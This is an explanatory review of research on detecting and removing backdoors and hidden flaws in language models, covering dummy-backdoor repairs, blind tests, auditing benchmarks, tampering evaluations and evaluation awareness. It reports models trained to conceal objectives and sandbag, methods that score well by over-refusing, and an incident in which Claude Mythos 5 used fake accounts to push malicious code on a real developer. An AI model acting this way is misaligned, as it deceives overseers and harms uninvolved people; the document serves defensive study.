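Transfer almost disappeared when the two backdoors caused different behaviors. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", and removing it barely affected the backdoor for harmful requests. Both triggers were strings inserted into the prompt, so having similar triggers was not enough for transfer. The researchers therefore assume that the developer knows what the attacker wants the model to do. If the developer doesn't know, they suggest planting several dummies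 with different behaviors, but they haven't tested this.

It is unclear why Bouger and colleagues found transfer between behaviors as different as writing German and writing in capitals. Both may need the same repair, which is to continue a web page normally. By contrast, removing the insult backdoor teaches a model to answer harmless questions politely, which gives it no practice in refusing harmful ones.

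### Merging the backdoors first

Other researchers try to make the planted and unknown backdoors more alike before removing them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, add their own poison to a training set that an attacker may already have poisoned. They place each of four rare strings, such as "mn", in 1% of the examples and pair it with a meaningless sequence of words. After training the model on the whole set, they fine-tune it on 128 clean examples, with and without the planted strings, to make normal answers more likely.

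The attacker's triggers included an inserted sentence, a sentence structure and text rewritten by GPT-4o, and they made the model abusive or unhelpful. None of the planted backdoors had these effects, but the method still reduced attack success to less than 4% in Llama 2 and the larger of two Qwen3 models. Fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples alone usually left attack success high. Before the repair, the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the planted word sequences, and the planted triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behavior, so the backdoors had partly merged.

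The number of planted triggers greatly affects how well the repair works. The table shows attack success after the repair in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, when the attacker's goal was to make the model give abusive answers.

| Planted triggers | Rare string | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
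| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

Kim and Lee think that with six triggers, the model may learn to respond specially to anything odd in the input. Planting many dummies to cover every possible behavior could therefore cause the same problem. A developer also couldn't find the right number by testing, because they don't know the backdoor they want to remove. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related design in which the added triggers lead to safe answers from the start.

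Kim and Lee's method requires control over the original training. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, start from a finished model. Their method, called Locphylax, has three steps:

1. Pick two triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and pair both with the answer "What can I say".
2. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean data and on examples of these backdoors, while pulling the latent activations for the two triggers together in the last layer.
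3. Fine-tune it again on clean data and on examples that pair the planted triggers with correct answers.

For the second step, they add a clustering loss to the ordinary training loss. Let *h* be the last-layer activation for an example, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average activations for the two planted triggers. The clustering loss is

average over examples with trigger 1 of (‖*h* − μ₁‖² + ‖*h* − μ₂‖²) + the same average over examples with trigger 2

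This formula omits the unknown trigger because the defender has no examples of it. Lin and colleagues found that its activations still moved into the same cluster as those of the planted triggers, and that it began to produce "What can I say" too. Correcting the model's responses to the planted triggers then also corrected its response to the unknown one.

They also disabled attention heads one at a time in a Qwen model. Before they planted the known backdoors, disabling a head in the most important layer reduced the unknown trigger's success by about 40% on average. Afterwards, the most important layer was an earlier one that the planted triggers also relied on, and disabling a head there reduced the unknown trigger's success by about 94%. This supports the claim that the planted and unknown backdoors had come to share a mechanism.

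The main test used models that judge whether a film review is positive. The unknown backdoor only added "Aha" to the start of the answer. Its trigger was a word, a phrase or a long passage, and the table averages attack success over the three trigger types.

| Method | Mistral, 7 billion weights | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
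| Distillation from a cleaned copy | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB, an earlier method that plants a defensive backdoor | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-Mixing, which mixes in weights from a clean model | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The last row averages 4.41%, which is the paper's headline result. Lin and colleagues report an improvement of 28.1% to 69.3% over existing methods, but Fine-Mixing's average is only about 14 percentage points higher than this result. However, Fine-Mixing needs a clean model, while Locphylax needs only clean data and access to the weights.

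Adding "Aha" is an easy behavior to overwrite with another short phrase. Locphylax also did well against backdoors that make a model give harmful answers or misclassify news articles, leaving attack success rates of at most 8.25%. It did worse when the trigger was a sentence structure, which still produced harmful answers 23.1% of the time. In all these tests, the defender apparently had clean data for the task the attacker targeted. Training on such data can teach the model the correct behavior even if the defender knows nothing about the trigger.

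### A signature shared by synthetic backdoors

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) plant backdoors only in copies of the suspect model, to learn which weights backdoors use. They first tested where fine-tuning stores a backdoor. Undoing the changes to the attention heads left the backdoor working, while undoing the changes to the MLP, the other main part of each layer, removed it. The backdoor was also spread widely across layers. It could survive when they undid the changes to a large block of layers, and it still worked when they shuffled the MLP changes between layers.

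Their repair has four steps:

1. Make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Fine-tune one copy in each pair on clean examples alone, and the other on the same examples plus a synthetic backdoor with its own trigger and behavior.
2. Subtract the weights of the clean-trained copy from those of the backdoored copy.
3. Score each MLP channel, meaning a neuron and its connections, by how much and how consistently the synthetic backdoors change it.
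4. Reset the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model and fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples.

If Δᵢ is the difference for one channel in pair *i*, its score is

average of ‖Δᵢ‖ + λ × average over all pairs *i*, *k* of max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ))

The first term measures how large the changes are, and the second measures how much they point in the same direction. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01 and reset 3% of the channels in their smaller Llama 2 model.

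ProtoPurify, which also learns from simulated backdoors, needs a clean base model. Li and Kim avoid this requirement by starting both copies in each pair from the suspect model, so any backdoor already in that model largely cancels in the subtraction. As a result, the score contains almost no information about the unknown backdoor, and the method relies on that backdoor using the same channels as the synthetic ones.

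The table shows attack success in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, averaged over five kinds of attack. The attacks made the model either insult users or refuse ordinary requests.

| Method | Insults | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 28.2% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples | 30.0% | 82.7% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 16.4% | 43.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 10.9% | 45.6% |
| CROW, which trains adjacent layers to stay consistent | 8.7% | 51.4% |
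| Resetting the shared channels | 2.1% | 6.7% |

The method kept most of the model's general ability. It was less successful against refusals in the 13-billion-weight model, where the attack still succeeded 26.5% of the time. The comparison may be unfair to CROW, because Li and Kim used smaller training steps than its developers had. They had good reason to, since even plain fine-tuning weakened the backdoors considerably with the larger steps.

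Another experiment casts doubt on the idea of a shared signature. Scoring channels only by the size of the changes reduced attack success on one refusal backdoor to 10.3%, about the same as the full score (10.7%). Scoring only by agreement between the synthetic backdoors left it at 77.0%. The size of the changes therefore accounted for nearly all of the removal, though the agreement term slightly improved general ability.

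The title's claim to need no prior knowledge is also too strong. Li and Kim took the channels they had found for one insult attack and used them against other attacks. Insult attacks with different triggers then succeeded only 0% to 5% of the time, but a refusal backdoor still succeeded 84.3% of the time. The synthetic behaviors shown in the paper, such as "You are garbage!" and "You are trash!", closely resemble the attacker's "You are stupid!".

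### How alike were the backdoors?

The results are easier to compare by what the planted and unknown backdoors had in common.

| Experiment | Triggers | Behaviors | Effect on the unknown backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouger and colleagues, main test | Same form | Different | Strong for some pairs, weak for others |
| Bouger and colleagues, emoji test | Different form | Different | Weak, and mostly in one direction |
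| Iwahana and colleagues, main test | Mostly different form | Same | Almost removed |
| Iwahana and colleagues, insult dummy | Similar form | Different | Almost none |
| Li and Kim, other insult attacks | Partly different form | Same | Almost removed |
| Li and Kim, refusal attack | Similar form | Different | Small |
| Kim and Lee, four planted triggers | Mostly different form | Different | Almost removed |

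A shared behavior seems to matter more than a shared form of trigger. Kim and Lee's result is the clearest exception, but their model learned both sets of backdoors in the same training run, which may have made them easier to merge. For a finished model, the evidence mostly supports using these methods when the developer knows the bad behavior but not its trigger. A developer who knows neither could plant the wrong behavior, remove it and leave the real backdoor almost untouched.

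Attackers may also learn to avoid the planted backdoors. Bouger and colleagues warn that someone could design a backdoor that takes very different changes to remove than common ones do. Iwahana and colleagues mention a similar risk but did not test it.

Researchers planted every unknown backdoor in these experiments, usually with a distinctive trigger and a strong link to one behavior, so none of the experiments tested a flaw that arose by accident. An accidental flaw may have no distinct trigger, or its cue may be ordinary language that a model shouldn't learn to ignore. A good test would be the flaw that Goodfire traced in OLMo 2, where a request for a particular format made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. That flaw arose by accident, and researchers could measure it because its cue is known.

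## Testing a fix on planted flaws

In many of the experiments so far, the same researchers planted the flaw, chose the fix and measured the result. They can easily tune a fix to a flaw this way without meaning to, for example by stopping the repair when the backdoor is weakest. A blind test prevents this by dividing the work between two teams:

1. The planting team trains a different flaw into each of several copies of a model and checks that each flaw works. It also trains a clean copy on the same ordinary data.
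2. The repair team receives all the copies without learning what the flaws are or which copy is clean. It chooses a fix and all its settings, including when to stop.
3. The planting team measures how often each flaw still appears and how much ability each model has lost.

Testing the fix on the clean copy shows how much it harms a model without the flaw. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs in a detection game, where an auditing team had to identify the bad model. In a round with image classifiers, one method picked the right model 82% of the time without help and every time with a hint. With language models, the auditors mostly needed hints. In one round, the bad model had learned to promise cures for incurable diseases. The hint was to ask for a story about a person with cancer, and the bad model tended to write happy endings. A hint like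 that would help a repair team just as much, so anyone running a blind test should report exactly what the team knew.

### Holding out whole classes

A repair team usually develops its fix on flaws of its own. If the planting team then uses new flaws of the same kind, the test shows only that the fix works on that kind. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) raised this problem for image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, noting that researchers train and test most defenses against the same attacks.

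In an early version of that paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to withstand small changes to every pixel, then tested them on six other attacks, including warping, artificial fog and artificial snow. A score of 100 means a classifier resists an attack about as well as the best classifiers trained against that attack.

| Size of pixel changes in training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Score against pixel changes | Average score against the six held-out attacks |
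|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some of the protection carried over at first. But increasing the size from 4 to 16 raised the score against pixel changes by 17 points and lowered the score against the held-out attacks by about 5, so a developer who tested only with new pixel changes would have chosen the wrong setting.

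In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored language models, enough to run this kind of test. The models have 1 to 70 billion weights, and each configuration has a matching clean model. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful text as safe, answer negatively, or disparage one famous person. The triggers include the word "pls", a Gen-Z style of writing and, for the disparagement, any discussion of that person.

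The researchers tried pruning these models, expecting a backdoor to occupy less of the network than general knowledge does. Deleting half of the attention heads cut the success rate of the compliance backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half of the MLP layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. A team that tested only these backdoors would have reported a partial success. But for the backdoors that produce negative answers, the same amount of pruning cut the success rate from 46% to about 26% and the MMLU score from 58% to about 44%. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the models lost about 42% of their score above guessing, about the same share as the backdoors lost of their success rate. With 90% pruning, the models scored no better than guessing, but the backdoors succeeded 61% to 81% of the time.

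Some of the 800 backdoors hardly work to begin with. Even the strongest backdoor for negative answers succeeded only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-weight model and 8% in the 70-billion-weight one. A fix tested on those would appear to succeed without doing anything, so the planting team has to leave them out. The team should also test phrases that resemble the trigger. One model whose trigger was Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation more dangerous than their own.

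### What eight out of eight shows

Suppose a fix removes the flaw in all eight of eight held-out classes. If the fix works on a share *p* of all such classes, the chance of eight successes in a row is *p*⁸. The 95% lower bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

*p*⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

If a fix works on all eight classes of planted flaws, that shows only that it probably works on at least 69% of classes in general. A fix that fails on three classes in ten would still work on all eight about 6% of the time. If the fix works on seven of the eight, the lower bound drops to 53%.

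| Held-out classes, all repaired | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 69% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Running more prompts on each backdoor measures those eight backdoors more precisely, but it doesn't raise the bound, which depends on the number of classes. Similar classes also count for less than the formula assumes. The eight backdoors that Bouger and colleagues planted all had triggers of three unusual words, so for a fix that teaches a model to ignore odd phrases, they are closer to one class than to eight. If the repair team changes its fix after seeing the results, it needs new classes for the next test.

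The calculation also assumes that real flaws come from the same population as the planted ones. But researchers plant flaws that they can build and score, not a random sample of the flaws in real models, so the 69% applies to other flaws they might have planted in the same way.

### Ready-made hidden flaws

A repair team can also test its fix on flaws that other researchers have already planted. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. They then had four teams investigate the model without telling them its objective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They first trained it on documents describing about 50 supposed biases, such as a liking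 for film recommendations or for unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit all but five of these biases, and it learned to exploit those five too.

These five biases would make a good test of a repair. A repair team could train away the habits it notices, and the team that planted the flaw could then check whether the model still exploits the five biases. If it does, the fix has removed some symptoms but left the objective in place. Asking the model about its objective wouldn't be a reliable check, because after training to resist interrogation, the model almost never disclosed it.

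*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers more variety, with 14 planted behaviors that include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each behavior has four versions, which combine two ways of planting it (demonstrations or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, but most of the gain came from the models trained on documents.

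An agent that misses so many flaws before a repair can't certify that they are gone afterwards. The planting team needs to measure each behavior directly, as *AuditBench* did with 50 scenarios designed to bring it out. The team also has to count behaviors instead of models. If a fix worked on all 56 models, the formula would give a lower bound of 95%, but the models share 14 behaviors, and counting those gives 81%. *AuditBench* set aside six of the behaviors for developing tools. A repair team that did the same would have eight left for its final test, and a perfect score would again give a lower bound of 69%.

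### Arbitrary retraining as a baseline

A planted flaw is a useful test only if it is hard to remove. In 2026, researchers checked this with 15 backdoors, which made a model do things like insult the user, mention cats or answer in Spanish. One team planted the backdoors, and another tried to remove them with unrelated training. The second team mainly trained the model to talk like a pirate. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that this kind of training had earlier suppressed the backdoor in some rebuilt sleeper agents.

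To account for damage to the model, the researchers compared the backdoor's success rate with the model's score on a mathematics test. Replacing a random 10% of the model's answers with nonsense would lower both numbers by 10%, so a fix is useful only if it lowers the backdoor's success rate by a larger percentage than the test score.

Many planted flaws were very fragile. Some of the models misbehaved only because a standing instruction told them to, and pirate training stopped this without lowering their mathematics scores. When the instruction was present only during testing, pirate training worked less well. The repair team then succeeded by asking the model to talk like a pirate and training it to answer normally, which apparently taught it to ignore instructions. The researchers include this method to show how easy such a test is to defeat, and don't suggest using it on a model that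 is really scheming.

Some of the backdoors that the researchers had trained into the weights resisted retraining and others didn't, with no clear pattern by type of trigger or behavior. On the models with resistant backdoors, pirate training reduced the bad behavior by only about 25%, on average, before mathematics scores fell by 10%. That is better than replacing answers with nonsense, but it leaves most of the bad behavior in place, so these models are still useful for testing better methods.

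Removing a flaw that pirate training would also have removed is hardly evidence for a sophisticated method. Many studies compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning, which is often too easy to beat. In the tests on the 15 backdoors, pirate training worked much better than training on normal answers.

One possible explanation is that any further training erases whatever a model learned last. To check this, the researchers had a model memorize the answers to MMLU and then gave it pirate training. It forgot very little, though a memorized answer may survive more easily than a complicated behavior.

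Fragile planted flaws can also distort the measurement of a fix. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li warn that auditing methods which fine-tune a deceptive model may accidentally erase the deception they are trying to measure. A team that planted deception and used such a method to check a fix could credit the fix with removing deception that the check itself had erased.

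### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

If planted flaws were always harder to remove than real ones, a fix that worked on them would work at least as well in practice. According to *Three types of model organism*, worst-case models serve this purpose by making the problem as hard as possible. Researchers build other models to show how a failure might arise in realistic training, as emergent misalignment does. A participant in the post's discussion adds that planted flaws can show that a failure exists but never prove that one doesn't.

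The evidence so far suggests that many planted flaws are too easy to detect or remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that simple tools can detect sleeper agents and that ordinary training can remove the backdoors from small ones. It proposes to test methods on behaviors that are already deeply ingrained in a model. In their unlearning experiments, Deeb and Roger similarly found that birthdays they had recently fine-tuned into a model were much easier to erase than facts from pretraining.

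How researchers plant a flaw can matter as much as the flaw itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 54 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method had planted it. Tools that examine a model's internals still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk. Quirks mixed into the model's original training, as a real flaw might be, were often harder to find than those added afterwards. The study tested detection, not repair, but it gives good reason to distrust a fix tried on only one kind of planted flaw. *The Model Organism Lottery* recommends against treating any single model's result as meaningful on its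 own.

Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined several public collections of models with planted flaws and found that most followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than the models they came from. Some of the smaller *AuditBench* models also leaked their training data. Of 18,584 texts these models wrote, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or company from the planted documents. The researchers checked 300 of these leaks and found that 41% had no connection to the prompt.

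One of the *AuditBench* researchers replied that the main results came from the larger Llama models, and that an unusual training format probably explained some of the damage to the smaller ones. Another commenter thought most of the evidence was weak, because a model trained to be poetic or flattering will follow precise instructions less well. This objection is fair for models meant to have an obvious personality, but leaked training data is harder to excuse in a test of hidden flaws, because it gives the repair team information that a real model might not reveal.

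Testing a fix on a severe flaw in a slightly damaged model can still show that the fix fails. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the fix works, because the damage may have made the flaw easier to remove. The 69% bound can't account for this, and planting more flaws in the same way wouldn't help.

### Fixes that work beyond one benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoided part of this problem by having agents work on ten alignment failures that the models already had. The agents optimized for three to five benchmarks per failure. In all ten cases, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents.

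The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to run in their other tests, so it was no longer a clean test of those methods. The better evidence for them is that they improved results on almost every failure in audit conversations, where an automated auditor invents new scenarios.

Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential. When one team of agents optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap and made the model worse by 11.9% of the gap. Three more teams each optimized a different jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods also brought almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they hadn't seen. Some methods scored well by refusing more requests. On one benchmark,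 the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 43.1%.

The fixes may also have harmed the models' general abilities without failing the study's checks. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores on knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although instruction-following scores fell for every one of them, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five.

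The hidden benchmarks covered new scenarios, subjects and formats, but always for the failure that the agents were trying to fix. For example, the researchers tested a method for fixing sycophancy on a new sycophancy benchmark, not on one for backdoors. They acknowledge that if a failure had no benchmark, their agents would have nothing to optimize.

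## Measuring safety when no flaw has been planted

A developer repairing a real model has no planted flaw to measure, and usually has only a set of tests that the model passes, often both before and after the repair.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share *p* of its uses. If a developer draws *n* tests at random from those uses, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

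(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. Lowering this upper bound to one failure a day would take about three million tests without a failure. These figures assume that the scorer notices every failure. If the scorer misses half of them, the upper bound from 10,000 tests doubles to 600 failures a day.

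The bound no longer holds if real use differs from the test. Suppose 1% of a million daily requests are of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails on all of them. It could pass every test and still fail 10,000 times a day. Attackers make this worse because they choose their inputs. A trigger of three random words almost never appears in ordinary use, so a backdoor that depends on it barely affects *p*, but anyone who knows the words can activate the backdoor every time.

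If a model passes 10,000 tests before a repair and another 10,000 after it, the upper bound on its failure rate is the same both times. To show that the repair helped, the developer needs a measurement that looked bad beforehand.

### Tests harsher than any expected attack

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) apply to language models the engineering principle of designing buildings to hold several times the expected load. A search for harmful prompts can show only that a model is at least as vulnerable as the most effective prompt reveals, so the researchers also tampered with the models directly by changing their latent activations or weights.

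They used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and kept eight versions from different stages of each method's training. They also included a model published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They tested 11 attacks, five of which used only prompts. The other six shifted the token embeddings, shifted the activations at deeper layers, pruned the weights, fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, or fine-tuned it on biology papers in two different ways. None of the unlearning methods included training against the five prompt attacks, so these stood in for attacks that a developer hasn't foreseen.

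The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio for the original model and for the best version from five of the methods. Guessing would score 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversary | 32% | 39% | 64% |
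| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting would have looked successful in a test that used only prompts, but tampering restored nearly all of the lost score. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. The latent adversary had made RMU harder to undo in the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, but it did not here.

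TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, was the exception, but it left the model barely able to write. The model scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original. *TamperBench* (2026), a later toolkit for such attacks, measures both harmfulness and usefulness after tampering, which helps testers tell a secure model from a broken one.

Che and colleagues then tested whether tampering could predict how well prompt attacks would work. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two ways of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack. They also tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which only the team members from the institute knew about. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. So fine-tuning usually extracts at least as much as an unseen prompt could, but this isn't guaranteed.

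The milder kinds of tampering were better for forecasting how well prompt attacks would work. Where shifted activations, pruning or unrelated fine-tuning recovered more knowledge, prompts tended to recover more too. Che and colleagues tried to predict the success of the best prompt attack on each model from the results of four other attacks. When they could use tampering attacks as well, instead of prompt attacks alone, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83, and the share of variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%. The correlations were weaker for the institute's private attack, though pruning and unrelated fine-tuning remained useful predictors.

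The evidence is less varied than these numbers make it look, because all 65 models came from one base model and eight methods, and most were successive stages of the same training runs. The researchers also tested jailbreaks on nine versions of Llama 3, including eight that other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to succeed more than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation with ordinary prompt attacks. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs.

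### Why tendencies are harder to test

Passing a tampering test is good evidence that a model lacks a capability. If the model still can't answer questions about a subject after fine-tuning on that subject, a clever prompt is unlikely to elicit the answers unless it supplies them. Failing is harder to interpret, because the fine-tuning may have taught the model something new. Deeb and Roger's relearning test can distinguish new learning from recovery of knowledge the model already had. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also helps, since Wikipedia articles on other subjects are unlikely to teach a model much about pathogens.

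The same reasoning doesn't work for a tendency, such as sabotaging code when nobody is watching. Almost any model can learn to misbehave. Che and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples jailbroke GPT-3.5. A model without a hidden tendency to sabotage could fail a test of this kind as easily as a model with one.

Passing is also less reassuring, because the tester has to choose which behavior to train toward. A model that resists learning to sabotage code might still be secretly loyal to a company, and a tester who hadn't thought of that wouldn't check for it. A developer could train both a repaired model and one that never had the bad habit toward that habit, and compare how quickly they learn it. If the repaired model learned it much faster, that would suggest the repair had only hidden the habit. But the developer would again need to know which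 habit to look for.

### Looking for what a clean model can't copy

In 2026, researchers proposed a method that doesn't require the developer to name the flaw. They had built the backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter, and used it as one of their tests. The method, *activation-matched fine-tuning*, has four steps:

1. Choose a clean public model as the *reference*, preferably one that shares a base model with the suspect.
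2. Run both models on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts, and fine-tune the reference until its latent activations match the suspect's as closely as possible. The suspect doesn't change.
3. Run both models on several hundred groups of ten prompts, each group on a particular subject or in a particular style, and measure how much the activations still differ at the end of each prompt.
4. Convert each group's average difference into a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for harmless groups.

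In step 2, the training minimizes the average of

‖*h*_R(*x*) − *h*_S(*x*)‖²

where *h*_R(*x*) and *h*_S(*x*) are the activations of the reference and the suspect on a prompt *x*. A backdoor does almost nothing on ordinary prompts, so the reference gets almost no training signal for copying it. When a later prompt does engage the backdoor, the two models' activations differ.

Prompts often score high when they only come close to the trigger. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a model with a precise trigger has to check similar prompts and reject them, which the reference model never learned to do. In the Harry Potter model, prompts that only mentioned the books had a z-score of 6.06, although they didn't set off the backdoor. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74.

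| Hidden behavior | Prompts that stood out | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to obsessive writing about Harry Potter | Harry Potter | 6.1 |
| Failing multiple-choice tests unless a trigger is present | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| Answering harmful requests that end with a secret string | Harmful requests | About 4 to 6 |
| Censoring topics that are sensitive in China | Those topics | 5.0 |

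The last row is the most relevant to real flaws because the researchers didn't plant the censorship. They found it by comparing Qwen 2.5 after its ordinary assistant training with its base model. The same comparison for Llama 2 showed nothing similar. However, they had included prompts on these topics, which a developer who didn't suspect censorship might not have done.

A developer also has to decide which scores are high enough to investigate. The researchers scored more than 500 groups. If the scores for harmless groups follow a bell curve, one or two would exceed 2.74 by chance, so the clue about fictional series could easily be mistaken for noise, though a score of 6 would not be. In a control with a model that had no backdoor, the differences were much smaller, and most of the top groups' scores fell when the researchers repeated the matching with other ordinary prompts.

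The method assumes that the reference doesn't have the flaw. If both models censor the same topics, comparing them won't make those topics stand out. A clean reference from another model family avoids some shared flaws but gives a weaker signal. In one test, z-scores for prompts containing the trigger fell from 7–10 to 3–4.

As with pruning, the flaw must also not appear on ordinary prompts, or the reference would learn to copy it. Because the method examines only the end of the prompt, it might miss a backdoor that takes effect late in a long answer. The researchers tested models with 7 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones.

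They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from the method by training the model to keep its activations normal near the trigger. This weakened the signal, but the backdoor then began to misfire on other prompts or stopped working reliably. The result is promising, but they tested only one backdoor.

Microsoft has developed a scanner that doesn't need a reference model. It gets the suspect model to reproduce memorized text, then looks for fragments that draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. It then ranks these fragments as possible triggers. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, Microsoft reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and works less well on a backdoor that makes the model write varied insecure code. The scanner and activation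 matching may complement each other. Activation matching couldn't recover the secret string in the third row of the table, because a random string has no related subjects to search.

Activation matching might also help check whether a repair worked. A developer could score the model before and after the repair, fitting a new reference each time. Suppose one group of prompts scores 6 before. If it scores close to zero afterwards, the repair may have removed the hidden mechanism. If the model's answers become normal but the score stays at 6, the repair probably suppressed the behavior without removing its cause, as pirate training seems to have done.

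The developer should apply the same repair to a clean model for comparison, since new refusals could themselves produce high scores. A repair that made the trigger more precise might also move the signal to prompts that no group covers. The researchers leave removing flaws to future work, so blind tests with hidden flaws would first have to show that the score falls only when the flaw is gone.

### Tests that the model recognizes

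The bound from clean tests assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

If the same share applied to 10,000 clean tests, only 400 would show how the model behaves when it doesn't raise the possibility of a test. The upper bound on the failure rate from those 400 is about 0.75%, or 7,500 failures in a million uses. Even this bound may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The 400 might also be unusual in other ways, such as being too simple to trigger a failure.

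Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of the same model, in which an investigator examined the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema finds that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. It would be more useful to measure how much the model's behavior changes when it believes a situation is real.

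During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. Better training may have fixed the flaw, or the newer models may have been more aware of being tested, in which case they may still have it.

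*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behavior deserves less weight in that case, since the model may be behaving well because it expects to be checked.

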